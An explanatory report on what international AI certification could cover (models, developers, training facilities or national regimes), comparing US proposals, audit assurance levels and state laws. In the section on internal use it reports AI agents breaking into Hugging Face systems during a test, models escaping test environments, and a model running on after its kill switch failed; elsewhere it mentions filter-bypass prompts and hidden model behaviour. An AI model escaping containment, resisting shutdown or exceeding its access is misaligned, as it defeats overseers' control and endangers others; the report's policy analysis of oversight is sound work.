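# What international AI certification could certify: models, developers, training facilities or national regimes

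## Certification and the four things it could apply to

International certification of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed way for countries to trust AI that they did not build and cannot easily inspect. An outside body would check something connected with an AI system against agreed criteria and, if it met them, issue a formal statement saying so. Governments and buyers elsewhere could then rely on the statement instead of doing their own examination. Comparable schemes already cover electrical appliances, timber and aviation.

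In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued for governing AI internationally because people can use AI products from other countries, and accidents or misuse can cause damage across borders, so every state is affected by AI developed under other states' laws. They listed certifications and licences, along with audits and evaluations, among the ways an international body could check compliance with its standards. Proponents of certification disagree about whether it should apply to the AI model, the company that develops it, the data centre where the company trains it, or the state whose laws bind them.

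### Certification, tests, audits and licences

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) defines certification as the attestation that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. An attestation is a formal statement based on an assessment. The US government's Energy Star label for efficient appliances certifies a product, while certificates under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, cover how an organisation runs itself. In both cases, the certificate holder knows far more about the product or organisation than the people who rely on the certificate. Cihon and colleagues see certification as mainly useful for narrowing that gap, which also gives holders a reason to meet the criteria because outsiders can tell whether they do.

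Cihon and colleagues count self-certification, in which a company vouches for its own product, as certification. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST, use "certification" only for statements by an organisation independent of both the maker and the user, and call a maker's own statement a supplier's declaration of conformity. International proposals for AI need the stricter definition, because a company's own assurances are of little use to a foreign government.

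In AI, a test is usually called an evaluation, and it produces only a result. Suppose testers ask a model 500 questions about growing dangerous viruses and it answers 60 correctly. Someone must still decide whether 60 is few enough and sign a statement of that decision. Carnahan and Phelps make the same distinction for products in general, where a test supplies evidence for an attestation but does not include one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any measurement or analysis of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that operate them. The narrower meaning is more useful here because it distinguishes evaluations from audits.

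An audit examines an organisation's records and conduct. The auditor reads logs, minutes and test reports, interviews staff, and works out how far the organisation has done what a rule, or its own published promise, requires. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC specify in *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, that the requirements are set before the audit, so that the auditor knows which information to gather. An audit can end in a report to the company's board and no certificate. Where a certificate is meant to last, the certifier repeats some of the tests and audits at intervals, which Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance.

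Accreditation is the approval of the bodies that issue certificates, based on their competence and impartiality. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for timber. More than forty organisations worldwide certify forestry firms against the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, and a single body, Assurance Services International, accredits all of them.

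A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and a certificate by itself gives no such permission. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, a glossary entry that reproduces the ISO/IEC wording, warns that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee either. A certificate's force comes from the consequences that others attach to it. A government may refuse a licence to any company without the certificate, or bar uncertified imports, which Trager and colleagues call conditional market access. The body that writes the standards need not issue the licences. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards by which national authorities license aviation personnel but, as Trager and colleagues point out, issues no licences itself.

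### Frontier models and compute

Most of the proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Definitions of a frontier model differ, which affects which models a certificate would cover. Brundage and colleagues include a model if its performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Trager and colleagues include any general-purpose model with capabilities sufficient to threaten public safety. A model more than a year behind the best that could still help someone build a weapon would therefore count only under the second definition. Brundage and colleagues define a developer as a company that trains frontier models or significantly extends their capabilities, which excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model.

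Training a model means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, by repeated calculation over a large amount of data. This calculation is called compute, a word also used loosely for the chips that perform it. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. If 40,000 chips in a data centre each sustain 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform (4 × 10⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁴) × (8.64 × 10⁶), or about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A law whose rules apply above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover that training run.

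Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest of AI's three main inputs to control internationally (the others are algorithms and data), partly because only one owner can hold a given chip at a time. However, running a model takes far less compute than training it, so anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can use the model without a data centre as large as the one needed to train it.

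### Developer D and three states

In a hypothetical case, Developer D is a company in State A. It has trained a frontier model, Model M, in Facility F, a large data centre in State C. D keeps M's weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet to hospitals, software firms and one or two ministries in State B. A and B are rivals. C has no frontier developer of its own and deals with both.

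B's government wants assurance that M will not give a criminal effective help with a cyberattack or a weapon, that M will not do damage by pursuing the wrong goal when an honest customer uses it, and that D will guard the weights, since a thief could run M anywhere and strip out its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues list misuse, unintended behaviour and information security among the four groups of risk that auditors should cover. The fourth is social harm, such as addiction to AI.

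If A and B are rivals, B's officials also want to know that M has no hidden behaviour that favours A, and that customers in B get the same model that the testers saw. They want to know that nobody is secretly using F to train a more dangerous model, and that A's regulators would act against D if it broke its word, even if all the victims were in B. Officials in A worry about leakage, meaning that an inspector might carry D's technical secrets home to B.

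### Four certificates

A certificate for the model would cover only M. The certifier would state, "Model M, in this version and with these safeguards, meets the agreed safety criteria." The criteria would limit what M can do, or what it does when testers try to make it misbehave, for example by setting a maximum score on the virus questions. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, M is a product. They reviewed seven certification programmes and proposals, four of which covered AI systems. Malta's government launched one in 2020 that certified a system for one particular use, after a review of how its maker developed and maintained it. Nobody had applied when Cihon and colleagues wrote.

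A developer's certificate would state that the company follows its safety framework and that the framework meets the agreed standard. A safety framework is a company's written rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The certifier would examine how the company makes decisions, who can stop a release, how it protects its model weights and how it responded to past incidents. The certificate would also cover models used only inside the company. Two of the seven programmes in Cihon and colleagues' review covered organisations. One of them, a proposal by Australia's chief scientist, would have certified both the company and its low-risk AI systems.

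ISO/IEC's examples of things a body can assess include an "installation", and a data centre is one, although Cihon and colleagues' definition does not mention buildings. The certifier of a data centre would state: "During this period Facility F hosted only declared training runs, and its operator accounted for all of its chips." An inspector would count chips, check who can enter the building and compare records of compute use with the runs the operator had declared. If other companies rented space in F, the certificate would cover their training runs as well as D's.

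The last thing certification could apply to is a jurisdiction, meaning a state or a union of states such as the EU, together with its laws and regulators. The certificate would read, "State A has the required rules for AI developers and enforces them." Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) to issue such certificates to states, and expressly not to firms. The certifier would read A's statutes and check whether A's regulator has the staff, powers and will to apply them. It would examine D and M only as evidence of how well the regulator does its job. This case needs two of these certificates, because D is subject to A's laws and F to C's.

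The 2021 definition also allows for certifying people. Cihon and colleagues rated such schemes poorly because knowledge of AI methods quickly goes out of date and a course certificate does not guarantee sound work. A diploma for D's engineers would also answer none of B's questions. Certification could cover more than one object, as in aviation, where authorities certify aircraft and crews separately and ICAO audits the states that oversee them.

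Any of the four certificates could fail in two ways, which Cihon and colleagues distinguish. The statement may be false, because F's operator has a hall of chips that the inspector never saw, or because D follows its framework only on paper. The statement may also be true but irrelevant. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the electrical cord but not the heating element, so a pot could pass and still give someone a shock.

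### Who signs

The object of a certificate is separate from the body that issues it. Cihon and colleagues distinguish the object from the applicant, who controls the object and asks for the certificate; the assessor, who examines the object; the certifier, who issues the certificate; and the audience, who relies on it. Suppose a laboratory in a neutral country tests M, and an intergovernmental body issues a certificate based on the tests. M is then the object, D the applicant, the laboratory the assessor, the intergovernmental body the certifier and B's government the audience. If a private association issued the certificate instead, the object would still be M. Both arrangements fit the definition in the international standard for product certifiers, under which a certification body can be governmental or non-governmental. ERA's *Certification body*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway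 agency, reproduces this definition.

ISO/IEC's vocabulary also classifies examiners by their relation to the object. A first party provides the object or is the object, so D is a first party when it tests M. A second party has a user's interest in the object. ISO/IEC includes regulators who protect consumers in this group, so an inspection of M by B's own regulator would be second-party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. For any of the four certificates, it would be difficult to find a third party that both A and B would believe.

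### What evaluators may see

Evaluator access is what an outside examiner may see or use. For a model, it ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. Brundage and colleagues describe this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. With gray-box access, evaluators also see some intermediate information, such as the model's reasoning steps or the raw scores from which it picks each next word. White-box access includes the weights and internal calculations, so evaluators can trace how the model arrives at an answer or train it further to see what it would do without its safeguards. Trager and colleagues expect that some evaluations will also require access to the environment in which the developer trained the model.

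Certifying a developer requires access to its minutes and security records, and the freedom to question its staff. Certifying a training facility requires access to the chips and the logs of their use, and certifying a national regime requires access to the regulator's enforcement files. Black-box testing of a model cannot establish some facts. Cihon and colleagues borrow the term "Potemkin attributes" for properties that outsiders cannot discover without inside information, however long they watch. One of their examples is whether a company tested its system rigorously before release, which foreign officials could not learn by questioning the model.

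For a government in B's position, the four certificates differ in three ways. The first is what evaluators would have to see and what expertise they would need to understand it. A lawyer who can judge A's statutes cannot analyze M's weights, and an engineer who can may not know the law. The second is how long the certificate would remain true, since D can change M overnight while A's legislature may take years to change a law. The third is whether A and B could both accept the certificate, if B's government will not rely on an inspection that reveals too little and A's government will not permit one that reveals too much.

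## Certifying individual models

People in State B use Model M but have no direct contact with Developer D or Facility F. Model M could give a criminal effective help with a virus, or delete a hospital's records while pursuing the wrong goal. Supporters of model certification therefore want the certificate to apply to the model, since it would cause the harm directly, as certificates do for aircraft and medicines.

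Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argued that a modern economy needs such products, but that they can kill large numbers of people if they are designed or operated badly. He wanted the US to regulate frontier models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, certifying each type before it carries passengers. If a model fails to meet high safety standards, he wrote, its release "should be blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety".

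His main evidence was a single model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company summary with the same title, credits Claude Mythos Preview with finding thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. This is the company's account of its own product, but it illustrates the argument well. The model keeps this ability wherever it is used, and a well-run company could sell it to the wrong customer.

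Evaluators can also test a model directly, without having to decide whether D's managers are sincere or A's regulator is diligent. They can ask M and a model from State B the 500 virus questions and hold both to the same limit. The tests are still immature, and Anthropic concedes that there is not yet a mature group of independent evaluators.

Finally, a certificate that D must obtain before release lets the authorities refuse M while refusal would cause little disruption. At that point D holds the only copy of M and can repair or withhold it, though this means a delay. After release, hospitals and ministries may depend on M, and criminals may already have used it.

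### How a review would work

Two plans from the summer of 2026 describe the procedure in most detail. Anthropic (2026) published the *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal, alongside Amodei's essay. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers under government supervision.

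The plans differ first on which models need a review. Anthropic would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development (R&D). M's training run used 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 17 times the compute threshold, but M would need no review if in a year D earned $300 million from AI and spent $900 million on AI R&D. Hassabis would instead use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks. Any model that scored above a set level would count as "Frontier-class", whatever the size of the company.

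Each trigger has a practical drawback. Before training starts, D knows how much compute it will use, so a compute threshold gives everyone advance notice, but the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. Anthropic accepts this and suggests that a capability threshold may eventually make sense. Benchmarks measure something closer to the danger, but D can only run them once M exists. D might therefore learn that M needs a review only when it is almost ready to sell M.

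Under Hassabis's plan, D would then share M with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Anthropic's plan would give an independent evaluator access to D's most capable models, along with unredacted system cards and risk reports. A system card describes one model's test results, abilities and safeguards. A risk report, which D would publish at least every six months, assesses the dangers from all of D's models together. The evaluator could also ask D questions and expect reasonable answers.

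Anthropic limits the assessment to four risks: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over an AI system, and automation of research that could make the other three worse. Hassabis names cybersecurity and biological threats, and adds tests for agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own. Evaluators would look for signs of deception and attempts to bypass safety restrictions. They would update the tests perhaps every quarter, and the standards body would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

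The most disputed question is who decides whether a model can be released. OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's plan the evaluator cannot block a release, while under Anthropic's the government can block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews and, once the procedure had proved effective, require frontier models to pass before deployment in the US market.

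Anthropic's version is further from the FAA's than Amodei's comparison suggests. A government agency would review the published documents and could act if it found one of four violations:

- D had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The assessment found that D's models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

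The agency could then seek fines, forbid D to release further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court first. On this design D may release M without prior approval, and the agency steps in afterwards if something is wrong. The only "certification" Anthropic would require from D is an annual statement that it has complied with its own safety framework. NIST's primer would call that a supplier's declaration, and it is about D, not M. The later, mandatory stage of Hassabis's plan comes closer to certifying a model, because an outside body would test M against set criteria and the right to sell M would depend on the result.

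Both plans include conditions that continue after release. Anthropic would require D to protect its weights, attack its own defenses regularly to find weaknesses, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Hassabis would have D work with the standards body to fix serious vulnerabilities that emerge after release.

### National plans and an international version

These are all plans for the United States. The US government has pushed developers to submit models for testing a month before release, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, and Britain's AI Security Institute has its own testing programme. In an Axios interview, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted his standards body operating before the end of the year.

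OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since planned a joint standards body, but they had not formed it when the press described it in September. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) cited unnamed people who said that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), whose title includes the body's provisional name, reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

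Even if the body opens on time, it may never certify a model. According to Stan, the body is expected to set standards for pre-release testing and incident reports, and to certify outside auditors, which this report calls accreditation. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays more of The Information's account on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026) wrote that the working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but members of the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

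Washington has meanwhile moved toward company-level checks. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September, and on 3 December the administration announced milestones for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and a committee of its board would review compliance by the end of January. None of the milestones requires a model to pass a test before release. State legislatures have also been cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by a Washington think tank, found that the strictest US state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did had become law. American politics has been slowest to accept the power to block a release, which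 is the strongest argument for certifying models.

An international certificate would cover markets that a national one does not. Hassabis would apply his test to frontier models from any country, but only as a condition for deployment in the US. If State A had such a rule and M failed, D could still sell M in State B unless B had a rule of its own. If B and C each ran separate tests, D would have to submit M to three governments' testers before release, under three sets of criteria. With an international certificate, all three states would accept one result under one set of criteria. B could also ask for tests that A has no reason to run, such as a search for hidden behaviour that favours the developer's home state. Neither Anthropic nor Hassabis lists such a search, though it is one of the first things a rival would want.

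Hassabis hopes that a US body will lead to shared international standards. ITPro objects that access to the US market is the only reason he gives for foreign companies to submit to US approval. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies with compatible rules, whose members would share advanced chips and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join as they met its standards, so a rival such as B would start outside. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries.

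The nearest thing to an international agreement on testing models is the Paris call for AI safety and security of November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that six governments and ten AI companies signed it, and that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models. The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Under the call, evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results should go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gives no timetable and no sanctions. The directory would help B's officials, but nobody would have signed a statement that any of the models was safe enough.

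### What counts as the model

To certify M, an international body would have to specify what M includes besides its weights. Customers reach M through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that D places before every conversation. D also runs a filter, a separate program that blocks questions and answers about weapons. M may also have tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code.

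These parts can decide whether M passes. Suppose the criteria allow at most 75 correct answers to the 500 virus questions, and M answers 60 correctly with the filter on and 310 with it off. "Model M meets the criteria" is then true of the service that D sells but false of the weights on their own.

Anthropic's proposal comes close to defining a version that could be certified, although its purpose is to decide when D must publish a new system card. D would have to do so when it released a model materially more capable than any it had released before, or one with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar ability. The agency would judge risk "as deployed", with the safeguards active at the time.

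The certified version of M can be defined as a particular set of weights, together with the safeguards, system prompt, tools and conditions of access that the evaluators tested. The certificate would lapse when a change to any of these could materially raise one of the tested risks. Engineers can easily identify the weights by computing a hash, a short string that changes if any number in the file changes. The other parts need a written description.

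Under this definition, changes to M would have the following effects.

| What happens to Model M | Effect on the test results | Effect on the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| D moves M to faster chips with the same weights and settings | None expected | It stands |
| D edits the system prompt so that M gives hospital staff shorter answers | Probably small | It stands if D notifies the certifier and a short re-test agrees |
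| D compresses the weights to make M cheaper to run | The file differs but M probably behaves much as before | The certifier suspends it until a short re-test |
| D trains M further on medical records | Any of the weights may change, and M may refuse fewer dangerous requests | It lapses until a full re-test |
| D lets M browse the internet and run code for hours without supervision | The weights are identical, but M can now carry out an attack that it could previously only describe | It lapses for cyberattacks and loss of control |
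| D switches off the filter for one research customer | The virus score rises from 60 to 310 | It does not cover that customer's version |
| A stranger publishes a question format that gets past the filter | D has changed nothing, but the results no longer hold | The certifier suspends it until D closes the gap |

A stricter rule would void the certificate after any change. It would be simple to enforce, but D would need a new certificate even after correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt. Under a rule based on material changes, D makes the first judgement about whether a change matters, and D has a financial interest in the answer. The certifier could narrow D's discretion by listing in advance the changes that D may make without asking.

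The certifier also has to decide what to compare each new version with. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in ability counts as material and D improves M by 4 per cent every month. If D compares each update with the one before, no update triggers a review, yet after ten months M is 48 per cent more capable than the version evaluators tested. Anthropic's wording would allow this if each update counted as a previously deployed model. Comparing every update with the last version evaluators tested would prevent this, and D would need a new review in the third month.

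### Use inside the company and accidents in training

A certificate required for release does not cover a model that D has not released. D's own engineers may use M for months before any customer does, and M may cause damage while D is still training or testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly review, reports that several developers have since confirmed that models escaped their test environments. In an incident on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. At the end of that month OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns, and a model that is never released would not need a release certificate even if it endangered the people who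 work with it.

The objection also applies to one of Anthropic's four risks, the automation of AI research. A model that automates AI research would do most of that work inside the company that built it, so a review shortly before release could come after the model had helped design its successor.

Supporters can reply by moving the checkpoint earlier, so that D would need a certificate before its own staff could use M for real work. The evaluators would run the same tests as before a sale. Anthropic's risk reports would provide some of this scrutiny, since they would cover any internal model substantially riskier than the ones D sells and would consider the dangers of using it internally. But the reports would come out only every six months. If D started using M internally a week after one report, outsiders might not read about it until the next one, unless an incident forced D to tell the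 government sooner.

The reply works for internal use, if someone can define when internal use begins, but not for training. A 100-day training run produces a long series of unfinished versions of M, each with different weights. Evaluators could test a copy every ten days, but D's computers would be running untested versions in between. The tests can also be dangerous, as at Hugging Face, because evaluators often switch off safeguards to learn what a model can do. Safety during training depends on how well D isolates its computers and how quickly its staff can shut a model down, which tests of M do not measure.

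### Openly released weights

Unlike D, many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and change the models. If D did this, users could run M without the filter, and the virus score would be 310 from the first day. They could also train M further until it stopped refusing dangerous requests. Amodei's power to reverse a release would have little effect, because D could not withdraw copies it did not hold. Anthropic's power to restrict a deployed model has the same weakness. Hassabis would apply his framework to open and closed models alike, but he does not address versions that others modify after approval.

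The best reply is to certify open weights against a harder test. Evaluators would remove the filter, train M further on dangerous material up to a stated limit, such as the amount of computing a small criminal group could afford, and then ask the 500 questions. If M still scored below 75, the certificate would remain true after most changes users might make. If it scored 310, D could not publish the weights, although it could still sell M through its own servers with the filter on. Treating the two forms of release differently is reasonable because their dangers differ.

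This works well for models that are far below the limit even after modification. It is less reliable for stronger models, because computing gets cheaper and people discover better ways to train a model, so a modification beyond the group's means this year may be easy next year. If the model is closed, D can then improve the filter. If it is open, the certifier can withdraw the certificate but copies remain in use, so the certifier should approve publication only if the model is well below the limit.

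Developers of open models have a commercial reason to object to a test that is harder for them than for their competitors. 李 reports that some people have a similar fear about the planned industry body, which could become a barrier to entry that shuts open-model developers out of standard-setting. Hassabis would put open-source representatives on his standards body's board and exempt every model below the frontier, which would spare most start-ups and universities. Neither measure would help a company whose business is publishing frontier weights, but the harder test is still justified if those weights would let a criminal group grow a dangerous virus.

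Another reply is to treat every modified version as a new model that needs its own certificate. A hospital in B could then refuse to buy an uncertified variant of M, and a cloud company could refuse to host one. This would protect customers from badly modified models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from running an uncertified copy privately.

A closed model could end up in the same position as an open one if someone stole its weights. Anthropic acknowledges in its proposal that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal or quietly copy it. The evaluators who gave M a score of 60 assumed that the filter would stay on, and it stays on only while D controls the weights. An examiner would have to inspect D to find out how well it guards them.

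## Certifying developers' safety processes

Supporters of certifying developers argue that many of the gravest dangers come from how a company behaves, and that no test of its product would reveal them. For example, the theft of a model's weights would be its developer's failure, because the developer gave the wrong people access to its servers or took too long to notice the copying.

### Why the company matters

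Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They want US law to regulate large AI developers much as it regulates banks and insurers. The rules would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its research spending, and would cover all of its risky activities. They call this entity-based regulation, as opposed to regulating particular models or uses of AI.

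Some of those activities do not involve a model's properties, so D could carry them out even if M passed every test. D might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks that protect against such people.

Other dangers arise when a company combines its models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a highly capable autonomous agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. Evaluators who tested each model separately might find little to worry about, but the two could be dangerous together.

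Brundage and colleagues add that a developer has many versions of its models at any time. D might have unfinished versions of M, previews for business partners, copies adjusted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find the public version well controlled but miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion about the whole drawn from one part.

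Another reason to certify companies is that an international body would have far fewer of them to examine than models, although examining a company takes longer than testing a model. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's note, cites projections that about 30 models will have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier developers in the United States.

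Amodei compared frontier models to drugs and aircraft, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think banking is a better comparison. A drug's maker can do little to make it more dangerous once it has left the factory, but a bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. A frontier model is more like a bank's products, because its developer runs it every day, changes it, and has to keep its filters on and its weights safe.

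Certifying the company also avoids much of the difficulty of deciding which changes make M a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in any of its models. It would also report major decisions in between, whether they involved a new model, an old one with new tools or a new training method. Someone would still have to judge which decisions were major, but D could no longer avoid a report by describing a large change as an update.

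Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. D's $900 million is below that threshold, so the rule would cover D only if it planned to spend more than $1 billion this year. A developer could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to treat companies under common control as one. Regulators would find this harder if D moved a subsidiary to State C, because A's regulator would need C's help to trace the money.

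They concede a more serious weakness, which is that rules for the largest companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer. An international scheme that certified only the largest developers would have the same gap. B's hospitals could buy M from a certified company while a criminal used a cheaper model from a company too small to need a certificate.

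### What an auditor would check

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what the rules should require. Brundage and colleagues, who include both of them, describe how an outside auditor could check a developer. The auditor would verify the company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The auditor would start with D's safety framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a state law of July 2026, lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from using models internally. If D's framework forbids releasing a model that answers more than 75 of the 500 virus questions correctly, the auditor can check that rule, whereas a promise only to take "appropriate measures" would leave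 almost nothing to check.

Next, the auditor would look for evidence that D followed the framework. For the release of M, the auditor would collect the test logs, the record of the decision and the names of the people who approved it, and then repeat some of the tests. If D reported a score of 60 but its logs also contained a run that scored 94, the auditor would ask why D left that run out. The auditor would also check that customers are using the version that D tested, and examine a model that D uses only internally.

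To check security, the auditor would find out who can copy M's weights and whether former employees still have accounts, and could hire specialists to try to steal the weights. The public service and the weights need separate checks because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, a company may protect its public service well and leave its training computers exposed. They also note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

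D's incident log would show how quickly staff noticed each problem, who they told and whether the repair worked. The auditor should also look through alerts that D never classed as incidents, because a short log may mean D is careful or records very little. Some safeguards are easy to test directly. For example, an auditor could have tested the automated kill switch that failed on 20 September by triggering it.

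Finally, the auditor would examine governance, meaning who makes decisions in the company and what pressures they are under. If D's head of safety can stop a release, the auditor would ask whether anyone has done so and what happened to them. Brundage and colleagues treat this information as a way to assess the other evidence, because an auditor who knows who wrote a document, and why, can better judge how far to trust it. If D refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion.

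### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends three weeks at a developer will know less than one who stays for three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it could find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in the company's documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
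| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that compromises the auditors' monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

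The costs are rough estimates, but they are small for a company like D. An AAL-2 audit at $1 million would cost about 0.1 per cent of its $900 million research budget. The obstacle is technical. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. They recommended it for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because AAL-4 requires chips and logs that can prove how the company used the chips.

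This matters most between rivals. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying safety cooperation between the US and China may require AAL-4, because only that level accounts for a company determined to cheat. An AAL-2 certificate might satisfy a friendly government worried about carelessness. If B's government suspects that A has told D to hide something, it would need a kind of audit that does not yet exist.

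### The certificate that already exists

Companies can already obtain a certificate for the way they manage AI. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess risks, check its own work and correct failures. An outside certifier examines this management system. The standard suits both a bank that uses a chatbot and a company that trains frontier models, and certifiers in many countries can use it.

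That breadth limits what B can learn from the certificate. The company chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and can leave out some of the standard's suggested controls if it explains why. The standard sets no maximum score on the virus questions or any other limit on what a model can do. D could therefore hold the certificate even if M answered 310 of the 500 questions correctly, provided that D had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and reviewed it. Frontier auditors would repeat the tests and consider whether D should have released M.

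ISO/IEC 42001 certification could still be a useful first stage. A company that cannot show who approved a release will fail both an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and a frontier safety audit, and it would be cheaper to discover the problem through an ordinary certifier.

### Audits in US law

Illinois is the first US state to require AI developers to undergo an independent annual audit, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. M is above the compute threshold, but D would be exempt if the $300 million it earned from AI were its only revenue.

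The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the company's published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied" with the law, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls. The lead auditor signs the results. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

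This is close to certification. Officials in B could read the published copy, although D may remove trade secrets and anything that affects US national security. Crowell & Moring reads the Illinois law, along with similar laws in California and New York, as covering any developer whose models are accessible to people in the state, wherever the company is based.

Under the law, a company has to report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft causes death or injury. D could lose its weights to a foreign government, report nothing because nobody had yet been hurt, and still satisfy an auditor who checked its incident reports against the law. An international standard should count any theft of weights as an incident.

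Two California bills from 2025 deal with AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers would have a reason to seek a certificate because it would help them defend themselves in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, which would help outsiders judge whoever had signed a certificate.

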